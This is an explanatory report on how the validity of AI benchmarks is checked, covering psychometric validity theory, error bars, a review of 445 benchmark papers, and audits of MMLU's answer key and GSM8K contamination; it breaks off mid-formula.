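# Testing the tests: how analysing published benchmarks and running AI systems oneself reveal whether AI evaluations are valid

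## What it means for an AI test to be valid, and two ways of checking

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, called items, and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the items to an AI system, usually a large language model (a program that generates text, like the one behind a chatbot), score its answers and report the share that passed. Because every system is tested on the same items and scored by the same rule, the scores provide a common basis for comparing products from different developers.

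*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarks to the early 1960s, when published reports helped computer buyers by comparing how different vendors' machines performed on the same prototype tasks. AI researchers began using similar comparisons in the 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored shared tests of speech recognition and machine translation. A speech recognition test closely resembles the task the system is built for, because the system receives speech and has to produce the words. Many later benchmarks are meant to measure something much broader, such as language understanding, reasoning or social bias. Psychologists call these constructs, meaning abilities or tendencies that cannot be observed directly. Test makers have to infer them from scores, and the inference can be wrong.

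### From a construct to a score

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the AI company OpenAI released in 2021, is a simple example of the steps. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe its construct as multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task as giving short answers to word problems, and its metric, or scoring rule, as exact match.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had people write about 8,500 problems and set about 1,000 of them aside for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. In one of the practice problems, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The problem asks how many she sold altogether, and the answer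 in the key is 72. A model may write several lines of working, but the grader (whatever decides if an answer counts as correct) compares only the final number with the key. Only a match earns a point, so a model that earns 800 points on 1,000 problems scores 80%.

People then read the 80% as a fact about reasoning, but that inference can fail at several points. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarises a 2025 scheme by Hanna Wallach and colleagues that separates the loose idea people start from, the explicit definition they give it, the test itself and the resulting numbers. They argue that validation has to begin with the explicit definition, because without one there is nothing to check the test items against.

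Cobbe and colleagues knew that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning, and that exact-match scoring gives these full marks. Arithmetic errors also lowered their models' scores, so they trained the models to use a calculator. Bean and colleagues would prefer the benchmark itself to handle the arithmetic, because laboratories with different set-ups could otherwise get different scores. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but add that anyone who treats it as a measure of logical reasoning in general should be clearer about the connection.

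### Where the idea of construct validity came from

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct. The term comes from psychology. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. Its subcommittee on projective techniques, such as inkblot tests, first formulated the idea. Two committee members, Cronbach and Meehl, then explained it in full in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

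They observed that some tests have an obvious criterion. An employer who has applicants manipulate blocks only wants to know whether the score predicts good work. A trait such as proneness to anxiety has no such criterion, so the tester has to build a case from several pieces of evidence. In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam (0 would mean no relation, 1 a perfect one). The test might measure anxiety, but it might equally well measure academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These results make the ambition reading look weak and the anxiety reading fairly strong, though more evidence could still change that.

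Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, restated his 1989 position that validity belongs to the meaning people attach to scores and the actions they base on them, not to the test itself. He named two main threats. A test may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, or its scores may depend on something outside the construct. Such outside factors can raise or lower scores. Difficult prose in a test of subject knowledge lowers the scores of poor readers, and a well-known passage in a reading test raises the scores of people who have read it before. Both effects have close counterparts in tests of language models. A strict answer format can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, while contamination, the presence of benchmark items or solutions in a model's training data, can raise its score by letting it answer from memory.

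Computer science took up this literature late. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019; presented at a conference in 2021) applied it to software that scores people. One example is the models that US health providers use to pick patients for extra care. The models use the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need, but less is spent on patients with poor access to care than on others who are equally ill. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black.

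Raji and colleagues applied the argument to AI benchmarks. They took ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, and objected to treating high scores on them as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. They argued that any finite data set is specific, and that these seemed to be collections of whatever tasks were available, chosen without a theory of the ability being tested. They did not dispute that such benchmarks are useful for narrower purposes. They also quoted Samuel Bowman and George Dahl, who had written the same year that nobody knows of a simple test that would settle whether a benchmark is valid. That may partly explain why only 53.4% of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence about validity.

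### Kinds of evidence

There is no simple test of validity, so researchers draw on several kinds of evidence. Some of the examples below come from *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), in which staff of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre review about 100 studies critical of AI benchmarks.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers ask | An example from AI |
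|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the construct in fair proportion? | AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues warn that scores on it do not predict performance with larger numbers. |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with those from other tests of the same construct? | Two benchmarks of reasoning should put the same models in a similar order. |
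| Discriminant | Do scores stay apart from those for different constructs? | Many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability, Eriksson and colleagues report, so a developer can pass off a more capable model as a safer one. |
| Criterion or predictive | Do scores match, or forecast, a result that matters in its own right? | A score for coding should help to forecast whether the people who maintain a software project would accept the model's code. |
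| Ecological | Does the test resemble the setting in which people will use the system? | Lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, so a pass in the exam is weak evidence of legal skill. |

None of these is decisive alone. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that when two tests of one construct disagree, researchers cannot tell from the correlation whether the fault lies in one test, in the other or in how they have formulated the construct. Agreement between tests can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of tools that predict reoffending from arrest records. These tools would probably agree with one another but share the error of treating an arrest as a crime. They regard construct validity as always a matter of degree.

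### Reliability, and how precise a score is

Reliability, which is separate from validity, is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Jacobs and Wallach compare reliability to precision in statistics, and validity to freedom from bias. As an example of poor reliability, they cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose score from a statistical model of teacher effectiveness went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next.

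Benchmark scores vary for two reasons. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. The items are also only a sample, and another 500 of the same kind would have produced a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as random draws from a much larger population of possible questions. For a pass rate p on n independent items, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed score and the score on the whole population, is then

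SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A single pass-or-fail result has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of passing. Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the square root of that is the standard error of the score. For a model that passes 80% of 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving its width would take 2,000 items.

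Comparisons between models have more error than people tend to assume. If two models each score near 80% on separate sets of 500 items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.5 points, so a four-point lead could easily be due to chance. Miller advises giving both models the same items and analysing the difference item by item. If the models' results correlate at 0.5 across items, the standard error falls to 1.8 points, and the same lead would be statistically significant by the usual test.

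The formula can also make a score look more certain than it is. It assumes that items are independent, but reading benchmarks often include several questions about one passage. On one such benchmark, DROP, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. The formula can also understate uncertainty on small benchmarks. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that with 100 simulated items, its 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. For a model that gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives an error of zero, while a Bayesian interval of the kind they recommend runs from about 84% to just under 100%.

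*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The formula above applies to the wider population. An evaluator who cares only about those 500 questions needs to account for variation between runs, but not for the sampling of questions.

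These calculations do not show whether a test is valid. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. It was actually detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition, which were visible in most of the positive images. Performance fell by more than 20% once the researchers removed the images with drains. Testing the model on ten times as many X-rays of the original kind would have shrunk the standard error by two thirds, but the model would still have been detecting drains. Contamination is a similar problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists it among the problems of reliability, but a model that has memorised the answers will get them right on every run, so contamination fits better in Messick's category of irrelevant help.

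### Reading the benchmark and running the systems

Researchers can check whether a benchmark is valid through benchmark analysis or hands-on evaluation. In this report, benchmark analysis means examining a published benchmark's documents, items, answer key, grader or reported scores. Hands-on evaluation means running AI systems oneself, or watching people use them, and examining what the systems do.

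Kane's 2013 account of validation, summarised in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), helps to show where each method is strong. Getting from a test to a decision takes a chain of inferences: from the answers to a score, from the score to performance on all similar tasks, from there to performance in the real setting, and finally to the decision. Reading a benchmark can expose a fault in the first inference, such as an incorrect answer key, and can reveal that the items cover only a small part of the construct. Researchers have to observe how a system copes with new items or actual users.

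Suppose a benchmark of 500 items has 10 wrong entries in its answer key. An expert can find the errors by working through the items, without running a model. A run alone would show only where the model's answers differ from the key, and either could be wrong. But reading the items does not show how much the errors matter. A model that answered every question correctly would score 98%. Correcting the key could not reverse the order of two models that scored 60% and 75%, whatever they answered on the 10 items, but it might reverse the order of two that scored 96% and 97%. Finding out would require their answers to those 10 items.

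Each method can reveal faults that the other can't. Eriksson and colleagues describe how Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues closely read four benchmarks of fairness in language software and found that the makers had not defined terms such as "stereotype". Running the benchmarks would not have supplied the missing definitions. In 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on programming-contest problems. It regularly solved easy problems that the contest site had added before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy problems added later, which suggests that it had memorised the earlier ones. The problems would have looked sound to someone who only read them. But the finding depended on the publication dates as well as the runs, and in practice checking a test often takes both methods.

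Analysts of published benchmarks depend on what others release. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that validity is hard to examine when developers publish total scores but not the results on individual items. Evaluators who run the systems themselves can produce those results, but their findings hold for the models, prompts and settings they chose, and new models may behave differently.

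An invalid score can do harm beyond research, because developers use benchmarks to help decide whether to release a model, and buyers use them to help choose between products. Eriksson and colleagues expect regulators to use them too, when deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks under the EU's AI Act.

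## A review of 445 published benchmarks

Bean and colleagues, whose review came out in November 2025, analysed published benchmarks without running any models on them. They read the papers that had introduced the benchmarks and recorded how each team defined its construct, chose its items, scored the answers and defended its conclusions. Eriksson and colleagues had started from well-cited critiques and followed the citations, which is a good way to learn what can go wrong. Bean and colleagues could count how often it does because they started from the benchmark papers themselves.

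### Choosing the papers

The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three on machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three on language processing (2020 to 2024). Of these, 2,189 had "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" in their titles or abstracts. Many only used benchmarks to test a new technique, so the team had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screen the titles and abstracts. It rejected 1,251 papers that did not seem to create a benchmark, 92 that went beyond text and images, and 324 whose main purpose was something else. Twenty-nine reviewers, assigned to papers by expertise, read the remaining 522 and kept 445.

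To check the screening, the team sorted 50 of the 2,189 papers by hand. The model had accepted ten of them, eight correctly, and had wrongly rejected one. Its precision was therefore 80% (8 of 10) and its recall 89% (8 of 9). Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 84%. Wrongly accepted papers did little harm because the reviewers could still remove them, but wrongly rejected papers were permanently excluded. At 89% recall, the review would have missed roughly 55 eligible papers. That estimate is uncertain because recall was measured on only nine eligible papers, and the 95% interval for recall runs from about 57% to 98%.

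### How far the reviewers agreed

The reviewers worked from a codebook, a list of questions to answer about every paper. It covers the phenomenon (Bean and colleagues' word for the construct), the task, the metric and the claims. One reviewer answered the questions for each paper, a second sorted the answers into fixed categories, and the first checked the sorting. For a random sample of 46 papers, two reviewers answered the questions independently. Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with a statistic called the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

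κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

P is the share of papers on which the two reviewers agree, and k is the number of possible answers. Two people guessing at random would agree on 1/k of the papers, which gives a kappa of 0. Perfect agreement gives 1. Across 30 questions, the mean kappa was 0.524, and the reviewers gave the same answer about 68% of the time. Bean and colleagues call this level of agreement moderate.

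Agreement between reviewers varied widely around the average. It was high on plain facts, such as whether a benchmark is publicly available (0.939), but much lower on several of the judgements behind the best-known results.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of papers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of the construct | 78.2% | 0.073 |
| A contested definition (share of papers with a definition) | 47.8% | 0.317 |
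| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% | 0.146 |
| Items chosen at least partly for convenience | 39.3% | 0.122 |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | not given |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% | 0.610 |
| Evidence of validity | 53.4% | 0.305 |

The two reviewers agreed on whether a paper defines its construct for 53.7% of papers. If they had answered yes or no by tossing coins, they would have agreed on about 50%, and if each had said yes to a random 78% of papers, on about 66%. Either the papers are vague about what they measure, or the codebook is vague about what counts as a definition. The 78.2% of papers recorded as defining their construct is therefore a rough figure, and another team could easily get a different one.

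### What they found

Taken at face value, the first two rows of the table mean that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that the reviewers considered widely accepted. But a "contested" definition can still be clear, because a team can state exactly what it means by harmlessness even if other researchers prefer a different meaning. Bean and colleagues advise teams to state a definition in such cases. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the press release for the review, blurs this distinction by describing around half of the benchmarks as aiming at abstract ideas "without clearly defining" them.

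The reviewers sorted tasks by how closely they resemble real use. Writing a database query from a plain-language request counts as a complete real-world task. Shopping on a mock website to fulfil requests collected from real people counts as partly real, and 32.3% of benchmarks had such tasks. Representative tasks, such as exam-style science questions, appeared in 36.9% of benchmarks, and constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe, appeared in 40.7%. Some benchmarks fall into more than one group.

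Convenience sampling means using whatever data are easy to get. In their results, Bean and colleagues report that 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it exclusively and "another 27.0%" partly, for a total of 39.3%. They later give 27.0% as if it were the total, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety evaluation, repeats only that number. 39.3% is the better reading because the wording in the results is more specific.

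Two of the figures on validity overstate how much evidence the papers gave. The 53.4% of papers that offer evidence include some that merely suggest their design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs. Bean and colleagues also report that 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, but according to the codebook's counts, the reviewers had judged 119 of these benchmarks to be realistic already. Only 23 papers, about 5% of the total, made an actual comparison, such as checking scores on medical questions against how well a model supports doctors in practice.

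### The eight recommendations, applied to GSM8K

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight headings and tried it out on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K measures up |
|---|---|
| Define the construct | The makers define it and attribute the difficulty to reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Rating how much of each skill a problem demands would help to separate them. |
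| Measure only the construct | Arithmetic slips can cost marks. A model could instead submit an expression such as 48 + 48/2 and leave the scoring software to work it out. |
| Choose representative items | The writers started from varied prompts, and other people checked the problems. Reworded versions would show whether models depend on particular phrasing. |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The problems are new, so this does not arise. |
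| Prepare for contamination | The benchmark needs a set of unpublished problems and a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers to find the benchmark in training data. |
| Use statistics to compare models | The set is large, and the makers report standard deviations over several runs. |
| Analyse the errors | The makers did not, though other researchers later classified the mistakes and used the results to improve models. |
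| Justify the benchmark's validity | The makers compare their problems with earlier collections but do not explain how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general. |

Bean recalls in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that one of the study's academic reviewers described the recommendations as "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper". Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet all of them, but they ask teams to publish the completed checklist and explain any item they skipped.

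### From poor documentation to a bad measure

*The Benchmark Trap* concludes from the review that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack validity or evidence for it. The data do not support that. A team could collect real database queries, write nothing about validity and still have a good test of query writing. The reviewers also recorded whether each paper's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition. They answered yes for 435 papers and no for 18, and they agreed well on this question (0.854). They seldom found overclaiming in the papers, though it may be common in advertisements and news reports.

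*EvalSafetyGap* points out that some reported differences are real even though the statistics are missing. On 1,000 items, a 20-point gap between two models is far too large to be due to chance, while a 2-point gap may well be. For a simple pass-or-fail benchmark, readers can calculate the standard error from the scores and the number of items, but not the variation between runs.

A well-documented benchmark can still be a poor measure. GSM8K does well on much of the checklist, yet Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably helped raise its scores over the years. Although the 2021 paper hasn't changed, a score means something different once models may have seen the problems.

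The choice of papers limits the conclusions too. The corpus ends in 2024 and leaves out specialist venues and benchmarks that companies released without peer review, such as GSM8K, which OpenAI published as a preprint. It does include work from companies. 33 papers came from industry alone, and 186 had authors from both industry and universities. But every paper counts equally, whether hundreds of laboratories use its benchmark or none do. The percentages therefore describe what researchers publish at leading conferences, and the tests that developers rely on most could be better or worse.

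### Later reviews

Reviews from 2026 fill some of these gaps. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks their makers had specified in advance, 68% rely on single exchanges instead of conversations, and 79% measure safety mainly or entirely by a pass rate. Only 38% base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. The paper advises readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

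Yu and colleagues also show why a pass rate can be a poor guide to risk. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, 0.05% of queries were about self-harm and 5.93% were for sexual content. Yu and colleagues multiply these frequencies by the share of requests the model did not refuse, which gives about one unrefused request in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (They print a lower rate for sexual content, but it does not follow from their formula.) The two refusal rates are 13 points apart, but the estimated exposure differs 800-fold, even before accounting for how serious each kind of harm is.

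In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help assess 1,304 papers on benchmarks for agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools. They looked for realistic tasks, relevance to public administration, and measures of cost and fairness, among other criteria. No benchmark met them all. They set out to describe an ideal benchmark and deliberately ignored whether anyone could build it, so the finding is less damning than the title suggests. The paper also shares authors and some criteria with the 2025 review, so it is not an independent confirmation of that review.

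Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, analysed reported scores, and their sample is closer to the tests that companies use. They went through 61 reports by major developers and kept benchmarks that appeared in at least five, then added others from the research literature to reach 60. They wanted to know how many were saturated, meaning that the best models score close to the highest level reached and can no longer be told apart. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

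S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. When that difference is small compared with SE, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if S is at least 0.7. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 meet that threshold, and 14 of those have an S of at least 0.9.

The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated, while their ranking depends on it much less. Because the benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of items in the formula, so that the largest sets would not dominate. A benchmark with 1,000 items then counts as if it had about 32. If its best model scores 92% and its fifth best 88%, the standard error of that gap is 7.5 points and the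 index is 0.75, which is highly saturated. With all 1,000 items in the formula, the standard error is 1.3 points, the gap is three times the standard error, and the index is almost zero. When they tested this choice across their whole sample, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same one of five categories, and most of the others moved to a neighbouring one.

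A benchmark's age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The link with number of items comes partly from the formula itself, since more items mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those over five, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping test items private delays saturation, but only four of their benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit.

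Saturation is not always a fault, since scores crowded near the maximum of a valid benchmark may mean that models have mastered the task. The index measures only how close the scores are to each other, so it can be just as high when the five best models all score 30%. Even when scores are near the maximum, models may have mastered the task or memorised the answers, and errors in the answer key may be hiding real differences between models. Telling these explanations apart requires a closer look at the items.

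## Two question-and-answer tests: MMLU and GSM8K

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), a paper on detecting flawed questions, counts 14,000 questions in 57 fields, from chemistry to philosophy. Each question has four options, and the answer key marks one as correct. By late 2024 the best models were scoring around 90%. To find out why they missed the rest, researchers had to check whether the key was right.

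The answer key is sometimes wrong. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reprints a question about which of four events is a biotic factor, meaning one that involves living things, that could affect a population's growth. The key gives the destruction of the ozone layer, so a model loses the point if it picks the correct option, a sudden fall in the supply of animal food.

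### Checking MMLU's answer key

The best-known audit is *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), by Gema, Leang and colleagues, who re-annotated 5,700 questions by hand, 100 from each subject, to create MMLU-Redux. Annotators checked whether the wording and options were clear and whether the answer key gave the one correct option, and they traced questions to their original source where they could. The researchers estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error. Errors are concentrated in certain subjects, including virology, where 57% of the questions analysed had one.

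That estimate covers several kinds of fault. Some questions are ambiguous, some have no correct option or more than one, and some have the wrong option marked as correct in the answer key. A model that knows the right answer will almost always lose the point when the key is wrong, but it may still choose the option marked correct when the question is ambiguous. A knowledgeable model would therefore not necessarily lose 6.49% of the marks.

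Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance, two statisticians at the University of Colorado Boulder, used models to search for wrong answer keys in MMLU. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes their preprint of 1 December 2026. They ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 questions. They found 69 disputed questions, where all 12 models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. One was about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system would affect the US economy. According to the key, both net exports and GDP would fall, but all 12 models answered that net exports would fall and GDP would stay the same.

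MMLU-Redux had already identified wrong keys for 34 of the 69 questions. Yue and Vance found wrong keys for 29 of the other 35 and left six unresolved, so the key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of these. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option from the models on the other.

People had to make the final judgement because models often make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measured this on MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with about 26% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

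### Why 63 is a minimum

The figure of 63 out of 69 measures how well unanimous disagreement picks out wrong keys. It is a poor guide to how common wrong keys are, because Yue and Vance only examined questions that already looked suspicious. Dividing 63 by all 5,406 questions gives 1.2%, but this is a minimum, because their search misses a wrong key whenever any model agrees with it or the models disagree among themselves.

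The search missed many wrong keys. The 5,406 questions included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had already corrected, and the models unanimously disagreed with the original key on only 34 of these. Adding the other 51 to the 63 wrong keys that the search found gives at least 114, or 2.1%. If the search found 40% of all wrong keys, as it did for those 85, the total would be about 158, or 2.9%. Even that could be too low, because errors that experts overlooked may also be harder for models to detect. Contamination could also hide errors, because a model that has memorised a wrong key will reproduce it, and one such model is enough to break unanimity.

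A model that answered every question correctly would score at most 98.8% if 63 of the answers in the key are wrong, and at most 97.9% if 114 are. A model could score higher only by matching some of those wrong answers, either by luck or from memory.

Correcting the errors that Yue and Vance found would not change the order of their 12 models, because every model lost the point on all 69 questions and would regain the same 61 points. Some of the 51 errors that the search missed could change the order, because some models may have earned a point for matching a wrong key. Stanford AI Lab's summary of *Fantastic Bugs* gives an example from GSM8K, where earlier research had found an error rate of up to 5%. After the benchmark was revised, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second among the models compared.

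Corrections can be much larger on harder tests, where even the people who write the answer key may make mistakes. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed six physics benchmarks together with models' answers. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Some of that rise came from the experts repairing some questions and excluding others. An audit that concentrates on answers marked wrong is also bound to raise scores, because it won't find wrong answers that the grader accepted.

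### New problems to match GSM8K

Even with a perfect answer key, a model might answer correctly because it remembers the problems rather than because it solves them. A team led by Hugh Zhang at the data company Scale AI tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They created GSM1k, a set of roughly 1,200 new school mathematics problems written by people without help from language models. They matched it to GSM8K on the share of problems that people solve, the number of steps and the size of the answers. They kept the problems private so that no model could have trained on them.

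A model that has learned the skill should do about equally well on both sets. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set (the first version of the paper reported up to 13). Chance is unlikely to explain an 8-point drop. With 1,200 problems in each set and scores near 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so the drop is about five standard errors.

Most of the strongest models scored almost as well on the new problems as on GSM8K, which suggests that the new problems were not simply harder. Zhang's team also estimated how likely each model was to generate GSM8K's text word for word. Models that were more likely to do so tended to have larger drops in score, though the relationship was loose. Partial memorisation is therefore the best explanation for the largest drops. The strongest models may have seen GSM8K too, but they could also solve problems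 they had not seen.

### Changing the names, the numbers and the clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables, then generated 50 versions of each. They also made easier and harder versions by removing or adding clauses. For another set, GSM-NoOp, they inserted a statement that seems relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and the inserted statement is that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. The answer is still 190, but some models subtracted the five.

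Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. Adding the extra statement lowered scores far more, by up to 65%. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the lower scores on the reworded problems. They concluded from the results as a whole that the models match patterns rather than reason formally.

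Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, objected within weeks that much of the variation was expected by chance. On 100 questions, a model that scores 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so a drop of 5 or 6 points is weak evidence. When they ran a statistical test on each model separately, only four of the 25 showed a significant difference, and one of those had done better on the new versions. They accepted that many models had declined slightly, and that separate tests can miss a trend shared by all the models. But related models, such as two versions of the same product, are not independent evidence of a trend.

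They also argued that the new versions were harder. The template printed in the paper replaces the 62 in the original problem with a number between 100 and 500. Models make more mistakes with larger numbers, even when they choose the right operations. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, would get all three of that problem's sums right 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original, and 82.1% of the time with the template's. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For a small Llama model, though, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points, and both estimates cover just one of the 100 templates.

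Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, had more to go on, because they ran 20 of the models again and had the result for every question. Their statistical model allows for some templates being harder than others and compares each original with its own variants. They found a significant change in eight of the 20 models, before correcting for the number of tests. They then measured how large the numbers in each question are:

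γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The sum runs over the whole numbers n written in digits in the question. A problem with the numbers 20 and 5 has a γ of 2, and one with 200 and 50 has a γ of 4. The numbers in GSM-Symbolic were larger overall than those in the original problems, contrary to Mirzadeh and colleagues' claim. After adjusting for this difference, half of the remaining cases were no longer statistically significant.

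Długosz and colleagues also changed the worked examples that models see before each question, trying plainer wording, a fixed layout and answers written as computer code. For five of the eight models, the difference was no longer significant in any of these formats. This doesn't prove that the effect has gone, but a general inability to reason should not depend so much on how the examples are written. The models that still showed a drop seemed to have different weaknesses, such as arithmetic or keeping track of which number belongs to which object.

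So noise and larger numbers explain much of the decline on reworded problems, though a few small models really were fragile. Neither noise nor larger numbers explains GPT-4o's 32-point drop when the problems contained an extra statement.

### Later models on the altered problems

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that drop may have occurred because many of the added statements were not truly irrelevant. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 was used to add a distracting statement to each of 1,000 problems, of which 945 were usable. On these, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by almost as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the added statements and judged only 117 to be truly irrelevant. On the problems with those statements, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically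 indistinguishable from no loss.

One rejected statement was that some of a basketball player's three-point baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers. That might well change the total, so it is sensible for a model to adjust its answer. Another statement passed because it doesn't change any of the counts: four of the boys in a group have sisters among the girls.

The filter could also have removed the statements that are hardest to ignore, leaving only easy ones. A second model judged the same statements and kept 36% of them instead of 12%. The two models agreed poorly (a kappa of 0.32), but the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either model's selection. The post makes a good case that ambiguity caused much of the original result, but this can't be settled while the original GSM-NoOp problems remain unpublished.

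Other kinds of alteration lowered strong models' scores after 2024. *Recitation over Reasoning* changed one phrase in the conditions of elementary problems so that the familiar solution no longer applied, and the scores of models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 fell by up to 60%. Results like this should be reported with a date, because they may not hold for later models. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes a study in which Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford tested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Most of the findings had disappeared or become much weaker within 15 months of publication.

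### Easy questions, sixteen answers

The most recent large test of this kind is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark published on 24 November 2026. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three variants with changed names, order or layout. More than half of the questions include an image. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

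Each model answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of single answers that are correct, and the five best models got 96% to 98%. The stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which makes 16 correct answers. For one family it is

∏ C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

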